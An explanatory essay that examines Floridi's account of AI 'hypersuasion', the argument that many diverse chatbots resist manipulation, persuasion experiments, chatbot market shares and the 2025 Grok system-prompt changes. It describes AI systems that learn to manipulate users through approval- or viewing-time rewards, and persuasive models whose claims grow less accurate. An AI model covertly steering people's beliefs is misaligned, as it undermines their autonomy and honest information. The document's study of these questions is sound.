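# Would many diverse AI models make people harder to manipulate? Floridi's argument for pluralism and its weak points

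## What does Floridi propose, and what do its terms mean?

Luciano Floridi is an Italian philosopher who founded the philosophy of information and Yale University's Digital Ethics Center. In 2024 he published *Hypersuasion* in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. The title is his word for AI persuasion that is personalised, constant, cheap and aimed at very many people. Floridi regards it as a new and powerful form of influence, and he closes the article with a short list of defences, including fair competition among the actors involved.

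That item is related to a broader idea, pluralism about AI models. If people could turn to many different models with many different owners, perhaps no owner could do much to distort what they believe, because rivals would contradict the slant or drown it out. The idea is familiar from the press. A town with five newspapers is harder to mislead than a town with one, at least if the five have different owners, print different things and people read more than one.

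Pluralism is most relevant to chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, a system that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. A person who asks a chatbot about a medicine or an election usually gets one fluent answer, whereas a search engine would return a page of links to compare. Whoever shapes that answer has some influence over the reader.

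### How a provider can steer the answers

A provider is the company or body that runs a chatbot and decides how it behaves. It can shape answers at several points, and doing so at some points leaves far fewer traces than at others. Suppose a town is about to vote on a tax on data centres, and a resident asks a chatbot whether the tax is a good idea. The chatbot's provider owns two of the data centres.

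The earliest point is the training data. A language model gains most of its abilities by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text, which the provider chooses. If the company left out the newspapers that had covered the data centres' water use, the model's answers would contain less information about it. But it is hard to predict how removing one small part of the collection will affect the model, and a company trying to win a vote in three weeks would not start with the training data.

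Post-training is the later stage in which a provider shapes a model's manner, values and refusals. People or other models compare sample answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Suppose the written guidance for those comparisons favours answers on taxation that begin with the cost to employers. Although the guidance contains nothing about data centres, the resident's answer will probably begin with jobs, as will the answer to every other user who asks about a tax.

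A system prompt works faster. It contains standing instructions that the provider gives the model and that the user normally does not see. The provider can add a line telling the model to bring up job losses whenever data-centre taxes arise, which takes effect the same afternoon, and delete it the morning after the vote.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and the provider's software determines which pages the model reads and in what order. If it puts the trade association's study first and leaves out the town's own cost estimate, a model with no slant of its own will write a slanted answer, though every sentence in it may be true and properly referenced. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction to a journal's special issues on the subject, Floridi (2024) focuses mainly on this kind of power. His example is the recommender system, the software that picks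 a user's next video or news item, and he warns that AI can sway voters by "selectively presenting or withholding information".

An AI system can learn to manipulate people even if its owner and designers never wanted it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by the computer scientists Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), describes two ways this can happen. Human writing contains plenty of manipulation, so a model that learns to imitate human writing picks some of it up. And when training rewards approval, clicks or viewing time, manipulation can be an effective way to earn the reward. The paper's example is a recommender that draws a user into a long series of videos. The user keeps watching because stopping would seem to waste the hours already spent (the sunk cost fallacy).

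Some companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter. Whoever runs such a model writes the system prompt and chooses the sources, so the original maker no longer controls them. That control does not necessarily pass to the public. Tan, Vincent and colleagues point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) that a model is of little use without computing power, post-training, deployment and oversight, which only a few actors can currently supply.

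### Persuasion and manipulation

A chatbot can steer an answer without manipulating anyone, as when it urges a smoker to quit and gives good reasons. *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you* (2026), a Stuff article on persuasive design, lists reminders to take medication and nudges to donate blood among the kinds of influence people welcome. According to the article, whether the same techniques help or exploit someone depends on who controls the system, what goals they pursue and whether there is meaningful consent.

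In *Sophistry on Steroids*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) defines persuasion roughly as influence on attitudes and behaviour without coercion, force or manipulation, and adds that it must be intentional. If a voter turns against a tax merely on learning that a favourite commentator dislikes it, the commentator has influenced the voter but not persuaded them. McKenna borrows a definition of the stricter notion of rational persuasion from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. One party rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude if the first brings about the change solely by providing reasons, the second adopts the attitude because they recognise some of those reasons, and the first intends all of this.

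The company with the secret line about job losses comes uncomfortably close to meeting that definition. Its chatbot gives the resident a reason, which may be a fair one, and the resident may change sides because of it, as the company intended. A distinction by El-Sayed and Brown (2024) has the same problem. They call generative AI rationally persuasive when it relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative when it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. A true and relevant fact that someone has included for an undisclosed purpose does not fit well in either category.

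Carroll and colleagues split the concept of manipulation into four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system can score high on one axis and low on another.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. More exactly, they use a diagram in which arrows from causes to effects connect the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward. If a path runs from a decision through the user's state of mind to the reward, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. A recommender that earns reward over many days has such an incentive, because changing the user's tastes today can make clicks easier to get tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues add that an incentive is neither necessary for manipulation, since a system might manipulate people by chance, nor sufficient, since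 training may never produce the behaviour. An incentive in this sense also differs from the company's commercial interest in the data-centre case. Pluralism is mainly a remedy for the owner's interest, and its effect on an incentive that several owners have each built into their training is much less clear.

Intent is harder to define. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Under one proposal they discuss, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent roughly intended an action it took if it had alternatives but could not have expected a better result from any of them, given its own model of the world and its own values. This proposal is difficult to apply to a language model because we cannot easily inspect its model of the world.

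McKenna avoids much of this trouble by following Floridi, who treats AI as a technology of persuasion, like radio and television, rather than as a persuader. On this view, the intentions belong to the people who use the technology. This fits Floridi's general view of AI. In ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi* (2026), an interview by Barbara Rosario, he calls AI "Agency without Intelligence" and says that his phone plays chess far better than he does with the understanding of his grandmother's coffee pot. He argues that a system that understands nothing cannot answer for what it does, so responsibility stays with those who designed, bought and deployed it. This view is convenient for pluralism because it directs attention to owners, who are easy to count. It is less helpful in the case that most concerns Carroll and colleagues, in which nobody intended the manipulation.

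Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Of the four, it best distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, because people generally know when someone is trying to persuade them and so can resist or consent. Covertness is hard to measure by asking users, since they may be wrong about what a system is doing and the question itself may suggest the answer. Carroll and colleagues propose a proxy, which is how poorly people understand the way the system works, though they concede that designers do not fully understand it either.

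Carroll and colleagues report one definition of harm, under which an action is harmful if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. But people constantly change their minds without being manipulated, so it is often unclear what would have happened without the action. Some influence also bypasses deliberation and does good. When a country registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, registrations rise greatly, largely because people don't bother to change the default.

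This suggests two workable definitions. Persuasion is intentional influence on what someone believes or does that leaves them able to weigh the reasons. Manipulation bypasses the person's judgement by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness. It doesn't have to cause harm, so a chatbot that tricks the resident into the wiser vote has still manipulated the resident. The secret line in the system prompt also counts as manipulation because its aim is hidden, whether or not the point about jobs is sound.

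### What is new about hypersuasion

In *Hypersuasion*, Floridi attributes AI's persuasive power to a combination of features. Its influence is relentless and enormous in scope. It is available and affordable, and it is efficient because machines generate the content and tailor it to individual users, who spend more and more of their lives partly online. Earlier persuaders mostly had to choose between tailoring a message and reaching many people. A good salesman can adapt his pitch to each customer but visits perhaps twenty homes in a day, while a television advertisement reaches millions with the same message. Software that writes a separate message for each person can do both, which is why Floridi thinks AI overshadows earlier persuasion in both depth and scale.

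Some experimental evidence supports the part about fit. McKenna describes debates that Salvi and colleagues staged in 2024 between people and the model GPT-4. When the model had no information about its opponent, it was about as persuasive as a human debater. When it had basic facts such as the opponent's age, education and political affiliation, it was significantly more persuasive.

In the journal introduction, Floridi formally defines hypersuasion as AI's pervasive ability to limit and shape people's capacity to decide freely and independently, by subtly guiding their thoughts, beliefs, emotions and actions "in directions predetermined by underlying algorithms". His examples include the choice of tonight's film, a school or a job, as well as political orientation.

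This definition differs slightly from the idea in *Hypersuasion*. It makes a loss of freedom part of the word's meaning, and a few lines later Floridi calls the whole phenomenon manipulation. In *Hypersuasion* he allows that some erosion of autonomy may benefit the people persuaded, their societies or the environment. It seems best to distinguish hypersuasion from manipulation and to use "hypersuasion" for the capacity, which its owner may use to persuade or to manipulate. Otherwise "hypersuasion is dangerous" becomes true by definition.

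Floridi's allowance for good uses is part of a wider thesis that persuasive technology is "double-charged", meaning that it stands in tension between good and evil uses, and that the forces pulling the wrong way may be as strong as those pulling the right way. He thinks it is a mistake to call such technology neutral and attribute all the good or evil to its users, as many people would. A double-charged technology is like the rope in an evenly matched tug-of-war, which stays still only while both teams keep pulling. If AI is like this, leaving it alone is not a cautious policy, because somebody has to pull on the good side through design, law or competition.

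Floridi (2026), in *Esto no es inteligencia*, the Spanish edition of a book published in Italian in 2025, repeats most of the introduction's passage on hypersuasion. He adds that intelligence can make people vulnerable, because it usually involves a willingness to change one's mind, which an unscrupulous persuader can exploit. This counts against any defence that works by making people stubborn, since they would also stop changing their minds for good reasons. Pluralism is attractive here because it would leave people open to argument and give them more arguments to consider.

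Floridi proposes four defences in *Hypersuasion*: privacy protection, fair competition, transparent allocation of accountability, and good education and engagement. All four rest on law and oversight. Privacy denies persuaders the facts they need to tailor a message, accountability means they can face consequences, and education helps people resist persuasion. Competition is the only defence that works through other persuaders.

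### From fair competition to many diverse models

Floridi calls that remedy "the development of fair competition among actors". The phrase mentions neither models nor diversity, so a reader who takes it to mean "many diverse AI models" is adding both.

The argument first moves from actors to models. The actors might be AI companies, but they might equally be the political parties, advertisers and governments that use AI to persuade people. An opinion piece on persuasive AI in the Taipei Times (2024) names state propaganda and the advertising-technology industry among those that have already built up their persuasive capabilities. Fair competition among actors that use AI could mean that every party in an election has access to the same model at the same price. This would be close to the opposite of pluralism, because one model would be enough.

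The second step goes from competition to diversity. Fair competition concerns how companies behave, and it doesn't guarantee that their products will differ. Petrol stations, for example, compete hard but sell nearly the same petrol. Ten AI companies could likewise compete fairly for the same customers and produce ten chatbots that answer the question about the data-centre tax in much the same way.

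Some of Floridi's later statements bring him nearer to pluralism, chiefly on control. In the 2024 introduction he worries about the immense amounts of personal information that AI systems gather, and the Spanish edition adds in parentheses that a few companies often control this information. In November 2026 Italpress, in *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati e l’impatto ambientale”*, quoted him as listing "who controls what" among the real fears about AI, together with data and environmental impact. Dartmouth's *AI and the Future of Content* (2025), a short notice of a conversation with him, mentions that he advocates responsible AI management "to foster diversity and democratization", but the conversation was about content and the wording is the notice's. These remarks show that he cares who holds power and would like more variety in what people read, but it takes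 a further inference to conclude that many models protect people from manipulation.

Others, such as the technologist Ramez Naam (2026), argue for many models outright. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* uses "plural AI" to mean the broad dissemination and democratization of AI capabilities. Naam notes that many people who work on AI safety would prefer a smaller set of models under tight control. He thinks they have it backwards, because he regards the concentration of power as the greatest risk. His argument is about safety and power in general, but manipulation by a dominant chatbot would be one example of what he fears. The anti-manipulation argument for pluralism is thus best understood as a combination of Floridi's account of hypersuasion and a case like Naam's against concentration.

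### The argument in steps

Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. AI systems can persuade people strongly, cheaply and in very large numbers, and their owners can use that capacity to manipulate.
2. A few providers control the systems that most people use.
3. Rival models would check one another, or would dilute one another's influence.
4. So a greater diversity of models makes the information environment less manipulable.

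Floridi states the first premise explicitly and briefly discusses the second, mostly in relation to data. The third is largely a reconstruction, and the argument depends on it.

One objection to the first premise is that persuasion is hard and AI is not dramatically better at it than people are. McKenna, for one, finds Floridi alarmist on this point. Even if the objection succeeds, much of the argument still holds. McKenna worries that a few powerful actors may come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. An owner who supplies most of the arguments has power even if each one is of ordinary strength. On that view, the second premise matters more to the argument than the first.

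A critic of the second premise could argue that the market is less concentrated than it looks, or that the power lies mainly outside the AI providers. If the persuaders are mostly customers of AI companies, such as campaigns, advertisers and states, then the number of providers is the wrong measure of how concentrated that power is.

Most of the objections are to the third premise, which contains two mechanisms. The first is checking, in which one model's answer exposes what a rival left out. The resident who hears only about jobs from the first chatbot learns from a second that the town has published a cost estimate, and begins to wonder about the first. Checking makes influence less covert, and so works against manipulation in the strict sense. The second mechanism is dilution, in which pushes in different directions partly cancel out, whether or not anybody notices them.

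Both mechanisms fail if the models are alike. Carroll and colleagues describe two sources of unintended manipulation, imitation of human text and training on human approval, which could affect every provider that builds its models by those methods. Checking also fails for a person who uses only one chatbot, unless a journalist or an auditor compares chatbots and publishes the results. A third objection is that, although rivals check one another to some extent, each new model is also another source of persuasion, so the number of attempts at manipulation may grow faster than the protection.

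The conclusion also has a weak spot in the word "manipulable". El-Sayed and Brown separate the harms that come from the outcome of persuasion from the harms in the process, and they think existing mitigation efforts concentrate too much on outcomes. If half the town uses a chatbot with a hidden slant against the tax and half uses one with an equally strong hidden slant in favour, the slants cancel and the vote comes out as it would have anyway, but every voter has been manipulated. Dilution can therefore protect an election's outcome without protecting any of the voters, so Floridi, who cares about personal autonomy, should want checking.

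### Three kinds of diversity

"Many diverse models" can mean three things, and it is easy to switch between them when arguing for pluralism. Provider diversity is the number of independent owners who supply the models people use. Behavioural diversity is how much the models' answers to the same question differ. Exposure diversity is how many different models one person consults on a question.

Arithmetic on the data-centre vote shows how much they differ. In each case below, a slanted chatbot is one that its provider has tilted against the tax. Where there are five providers, each has an equal share of the town's chatbot use, and residents who consult three chatbots pick them at random.

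| Situation | Residents who meet a slanted answer | Residents who meet only slanted answers |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, slanted | 100% | 100% |
| Five providers, all slanted the same way; each resident consults one or three | 100% | 100% |
| Five providers, one slanted; each resident consults one | 20% | 20% |
| Five providers, one slanted; each resident consults three | 60% | 0% |

The first two rows are identical. Adding four owners makes no difference, however many of them a resident consults, because they all lean the same way. Provider diversity matters only to the extent that it brings behavioural diversity.

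If one of five providers is slanted and each person uses one chatbot, the slant reaches a fifth of the town. If it changes the vote of one in twenty of the people it reaches, the company moves 100 of the town's 10,000 votes, where a monopolist would have moved 500. That is a gain for the town as a whole, but the 2,000 voters who use the slanted chatbot still get the same hidden push as before, and they see nothing that contradicts it.

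Residents can notice the slant only in the last row, where everyone who sees the slanted answer also has two others to compare it with. But three times as many residents now see the slanted answer. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether people weigh the three conflicting answers or keep the one they like best.

So having many owners can protect an election only if their models differ, and it can protect a person only if that person sees the difference. Floridi lists among the dangers of hypersuasion echo chambers, which reinforce what people already believe, and a fragmented public sphere in which groups no longer understand each other. A market with hundreds of chatbots, each with its own outlook and loyal users who consult nothing else, would fit that description fairly well, despite having both provider diversity and behavioural diversity.

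## Do a few chatbot providers hold concentrated persuasive power?

The town in the data-centre example had either one provider or five equal ones. The real market is somewhere in between, and estimates of how concentrated it is differ widely because they count different things.

### How large the largest providers are

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company, which makes ChatGPT. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, up from 400 million in May 2025, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what’s next* (2026). The gap between the two companies is wider than these figures suggest, because someone who opens an app once a month counts towards Google's monthly total but would be missing from OpenAI's weekly total in most weeks.

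Outside firms publish estimates that compare the providers on one scale. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports an estimate from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market at the end of May 2026. Digital Today (2026) reported the underlying monthly user numbers, which were 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Anthropic's Claude. Dividing each number by that chatbot's market share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, so Sensor Tower seems to have added up the users of all the chatbots, counting a person who uses two of them twice. Its number for Gemini is also far below the 900 million that Google was reporting at about the same time. Using Google's number would lower ChatGPT's share to about 42% and raise Gemini's to about a third.

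Counting sessions gives a very different picture. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that people opened six leading chatbots 76 billion times in September 2026, and that ChatGPT accounted for more than 81% of those sessions (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). OpenAI similarly said, when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, that people spent four times as long in it as in all other AI apps combined, which would be 80% of all time spent in AI apps.

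| What the estimate counts | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | Claude 10.3%, the rest under 5% each |
| App market share (Apptopia) | Early 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | Grok 15.2% |
| Web and app sessions, six chatbots (Graphite) | September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% each |

These estimates can all be roughly right. If many people try Gemini now and then while ChatGPT's users come back several times a day, ChatGPT can have under half of the users but most of the sessions. The concentration index (the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly) would be about 0.3 on Sensor Tower's figures and at least 0.65 on Graphite's. Sessions probably matter more for persuasion, because a provider has more chances to influence someone who asks it twenty questions a day. The number of users matters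 more if a provider slants a single answer in the week of a vote, because each person needs to see that answer only once.

The trend is also unclear. According to Apptopia data in Fortune (2026), ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while the share of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, rose from 1.6% to 15.2%. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar fall in ChatGPT's share of web visits as Meta AI, Claude, Grok and Perplexity grew. But total visits rose by 70% over the same period, to 9.5 billion a month, so a provider could lose share and still reach more people. According to Graphite, ChatGPT's sessions began to rise again in July 2026 after a flat year.

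All these estimates leave out the AI-written answers in Google's search engine. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. Many of those people have presumably never chosen a chatbot. A summary of a few sentences is less persuasive than a long conversation, but Google's reach is probably the widest of any provider. So "a few providers" is a fair description, and for most purposes it means two.

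A sceptic could still object that chatbots are the wrong market to measure. ChatGPT may have 81% of chatbot sessions, but people still hear about politics from television, newspapers, social media, colleagues and relatives. A resident who asks a chatbot one question about the data-centre tax may hear about the tax from ten other sources before the vote. The second premise is therefore true of chatbots, but how much that matters depends on how much people come to rely on them and how much a conversation with one can change their views.

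### McKenna's doubts about superhuman persuasion

McKenna takes a position between Floridi and those who think AI adds almost nothing to older forms of mass persuasion on how much a conversation can sway someone. McKenna reads the research up to 2024 as showing that AI persuades about as well as people do. For example, Bai and colleagues found in 2023 that messages by GPT-3, an early language model, were as persuasive as messages by people on subjects such as carbon taxes and assault weapons. Matching people doesn't make AI very persuasive here, because political campaigns usually have small effects or none.

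McKenna's explanation comes from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that humans evolved to be "epistemically vigilant", looking out for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have their interests at heart. People can be fooled, but they are far less gullible than worried commentators suppose. If listeners' vigilance is what limits persuasion, better models may not be much more persuasive.

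Listeners' vigilance is a good reason not to expect mind control, but a weaker reason to expect AI to be no more persuasive than people, since the limit vigilance sets could be well above what human persuaders normally reach. A canvasser who gets tired, forgets the figures and runs short of time probably isn't near that limit.

McKenna's own worry is that AI could let its owner distort the marketplace of arguments. Ideally, that marketplace offers a fair sample, with the main arguments on every side and weaker ones in proportion. Human effort limits how far anyone can distort the sample, because somebody has to think up or rework each argument and then find a way to publish it. AI removes most of that labour, so its owner can produce so many arguments that quantity makes up for any loss of quality.

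Cheap production would be less of a problem if everyone could do it. But according to McKenna, the money, infrastructure and expertise needed to build and run a leading model keep nearly everyone out. McKenna names only Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta as companies operating at that level. Even with good intentions, these companies could distort the marketplace by promoting conclusions they believe. Requiring AI to argue only for true conclusions wouldn't solve this, because people disagree about which conclusions are true. McKenna's example is a chatbot that encourages vaccination, which people who trust the vaccine would see as a public service and those who don't would see as propaganda.

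This worry does not depend on AI being an unusually good persuader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter hears twenty arguments about the data-centre tax during a campaign, and that each one, whether from a chatbot or a neighbour, moves the voter's support by a quarter of a point on a scale of 0 to 100. If ten arguments favour the tax and ten oppose it, the voter's support does not change. Now suppose ten of the twenty come from a chatbot, which gives eight against the tax and two in favour, while the other ten are still evenly divided. The voter has heard thirteen against and seven in favour, so support falls by 1.5 points.

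A shift of that size can matter when one provider reaches millions of voters. In a country with 40 million voters, if a quarter ask a chatbot about the election and half of those use the same provider, that provider reaches five million people. If its slant changes the vote of one in 200 of them, it moves 25,000 votes. A campaign could try to do the same, but it would have to find five million people willing to listen, whereas the provider's users come to it with their questions.

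### What the large experiments found

Since McKenna surveyed the research, experimenters have measured the effect of AI conversations on a much larger scale. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) in the same issue, explains that each conversation had three rounds of messages and that the model had instructions to stay respectful and factual while adapting its case to the participant's stated preferences.

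On average, support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. AIhub (2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of ordinary advertisements in earlier elections, and that the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

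These shifts are points on a rating scale and don't translate directly into votes. A Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. The American election was also a hard test, because most voters already knew both candidates well. The shifts reached double figures on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. A local tax on data centres is more like the ballot measure than the presidential race, so a slanted chatbot might have its largest effect on the questions journalists cover least.

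*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average shift was 9.4 points. When they combined the most effective model, instructions and training, the researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

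The researchers also varied personalization, model size and post-training separately, so their results can test Floridi's explanation for AI's power. He puts much weight on tailoring, and the debates by Salvi and colleagues seemed to support him. In the British experiments, however, personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of using it added as much as one point. Larger models did better, gaining about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training mattered more than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

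The most effective instruction simply told the model to provide facts and evidence. It worked better than storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and the other techniques that the researchers borrowed from psychology. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that their models became much less persuasive when barred from using facts.

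The claims were often wrong. Across the British experiments, 81% were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination designed for maximum persuasion, nearly 30% were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive, since telling one model to make up information increased its errors without making it more convincing. The errors look more like a by-product of making a great many claims. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, although all were told to be truthful.

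### Are people still as good?

A third set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), directly tested McKenna's claim of rough equality. The experiments compared AI models with human persuaders who had good reason to try hard, including the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

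The models were more persuasive than every group they were compared with, beating ordinary people by 8.2 points, tournament winners by 5.6, canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, the debaters put more facts into their messages but were still 4.1 points behind. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was reliably above the AI average. In a separate experiment with real money, the AI raised considerably more for Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had spent years collecting for the charity.

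So AI is now more persuasive than people, at least in text and among strangers. Its advantage comes from writing more and writing faster, which is less mysterious than the word "hypersuasion" may suggest. A debater wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. This is close to McKenna's point about the quantity of arguments across society, but here quantity also matters within a single conversation.

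The same experiments cast some doubt on vigilance, people's ability to spot untrustworthy speakers. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt that they had learned something from false claims about as often as from true ones. Vigilance may work better for judging a speaker's motives than for judging facts, but people have little to judge when the speaker is a polite stranger with no visible motive. The same is largely true of a chatbot whose owner has a hidden interest.

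McKenna's view has more support when the effects are measured later. In the American study about a third of the effect remained after a month, and in the 2025 British experiments between 36% and 42% did. The 2026 team contacted its participants again after five to ten months. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. One conversation in spring will not decide an autumn election, but a provider's chatbot can talk to the same users every week, and the provider can add a line to the system prompt a few days before the vote. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

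These experiments also differ from ordinary use. Researchers instructed the models to persuade and paid participants for conversations that lasted nine minutes on average in the 2025 study and typically fourteen in the first three experiments of 2026. Few people would discuss housing policy with a chatbot for that long unpaid. Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). If a provider quietly slanted its chatbot, the influence would be milder, because an answer that had to pass as neutral couldn't contain 37 claims for one side, but users would have no warning. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters more.

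On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of the first premise. A conversation with AI can change political opinions more than an advertisement or a conversation with a skilled human stranger can. Most of the change disappears within a year. The results don't suggest that a chatbot can make most people believe whatever its owner likes. Floridi's emphasis on personal tailoring also looks misplaced, at least for political arguments.

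### What exactly is concentrated?

The experiments complicate McKenna's point about the cost of entry. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model from Meta that can run on a laptop and added a second model trained to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. The 2026 experiments used models from four competing companies. This kind of persuasive skill isn't limited to two or three firms, and it will probably become cheaper.

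An audience is much harder to acquire. Whoever runs that small model still has to get voters to talk to it, and the 2026 paper notes that exposure varies far more than the persuasiveness of any one message, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. A campaign has to buy exposure or send people unsolicited messages. OpenAI and Google already have exposure that a rival with an equally persuasive model would lack, because people habitually ask their chatbots about recipes, tax forms and rashes, and sometimes about politics.

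Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. The first favours whoever can afford the best systems, which supports the earlier objection that the real persuaders are the AI companies' customers. The second favours the suppliers, even when all sides have equal access, because a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. If both campaigns on the data-centre tax write their messages with the same company's model, and the model argues fluently against the tax but adds caveats when asked to argue for it, the supplier has influenced the vote without addressing voters itself.

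The same paper acknowledges that influence could become less concentrated instead. Cheap persuasion might help a small charity or a group of residents who could never have afforded professional canvassers. That would weaken McKenna's conclusion, though mainly for campaigns that people run themselves. It would do little to reduce the influence of the answers that millions of people get when they ask a popular chatbot directly.

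### When Grok's answers changed

Outsiders can rarely see a provider change its chatbot's politics. The best-known exceptions are several 2025 episodes involving Grok, which answers questions in its own app and publicly on the social network X. Elon Musk controls both Grok and X.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok to reveal its instructions found one to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about unrelated topics such as baseball. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then published the prompts and promised closer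 checks on who could edit them.

xAI itself made the changes in July. Musk had publicly complained that some of Grok's answers repeated mainstream media views, and xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model. The company said the update had been active for 16 hours and had restored old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people.

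A less noticed change that month is more relevant to manipulation. The New York Times (2025), in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, reported that when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates, a favourite concern of his. The newspaper also asked different versions of Grok 41 political questions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

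These episodes show that an owner can bring a chatbot's answers into line with their own opinions within hours, and for everyone who asks. If xAI's explanations are true, one employee changed Grok's answers without the company's approval on at least two occasions, so people other than owners may also be able to misuse a popular chatbot. The control was also crude. A third of Grok's answers moved to the left, which an owner who wanted to move it steadily to the right would not have chosen.

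The Grok episodes don't show whether any user's opinions changed. Nobody surveyed Grok's users before and after, and many people who saw the South African replies ridiculed them. The episodes also aren't a fair sample of what providers do. People noticed the change in May because Grok inserted the subject into conversations about baseball, in public, where strangers could compare its replies. If a chatbot had only become a little more favourable to one side when users asked about that side in private, people might not have noticed. We don't know how often this happens.

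### Baker on power that nobody has used

Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Google has used its reach to swing a vote, so counting that reach against them may seem unfair. C. Edwin Baker, an American legal scholar, answered a similar defence of large media companies in *Media Concentration and Democracy* (2007). He argued that a democracy should spread media ownership as widely as is practical, whether or not the existing owners behave well.

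Part of Baker's case is about equality. Democracies give each citizen one vote on the principle that political power should be widely shared, and the power to address the public is a form of political power. The other part is about safety and is closer to the argument about chatbots. An owner with a very large audience may leave the editors alone for twenty years and then intervene in a decisive election. Baker's standard example was Silvio Berlusconi, who owned Italy's main private television channels and used them on his way to becoming prime minister. By the time an owner intervenes, it is too late to prevent the concentration. Baker therefore thought that a democracy shouldn't run the risk, even if owners seldom or never abuse their position.

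He also warned against relying on ordinary competition law, which mainly concerns whether a company can raise its prices. A newspaper might face enough competition to keep its price down and still have far too much influence over an election, and so might a chatbot that most people use for free. Even if falling market shares benefit subscribers, they may be poor evidence about providers' political power.

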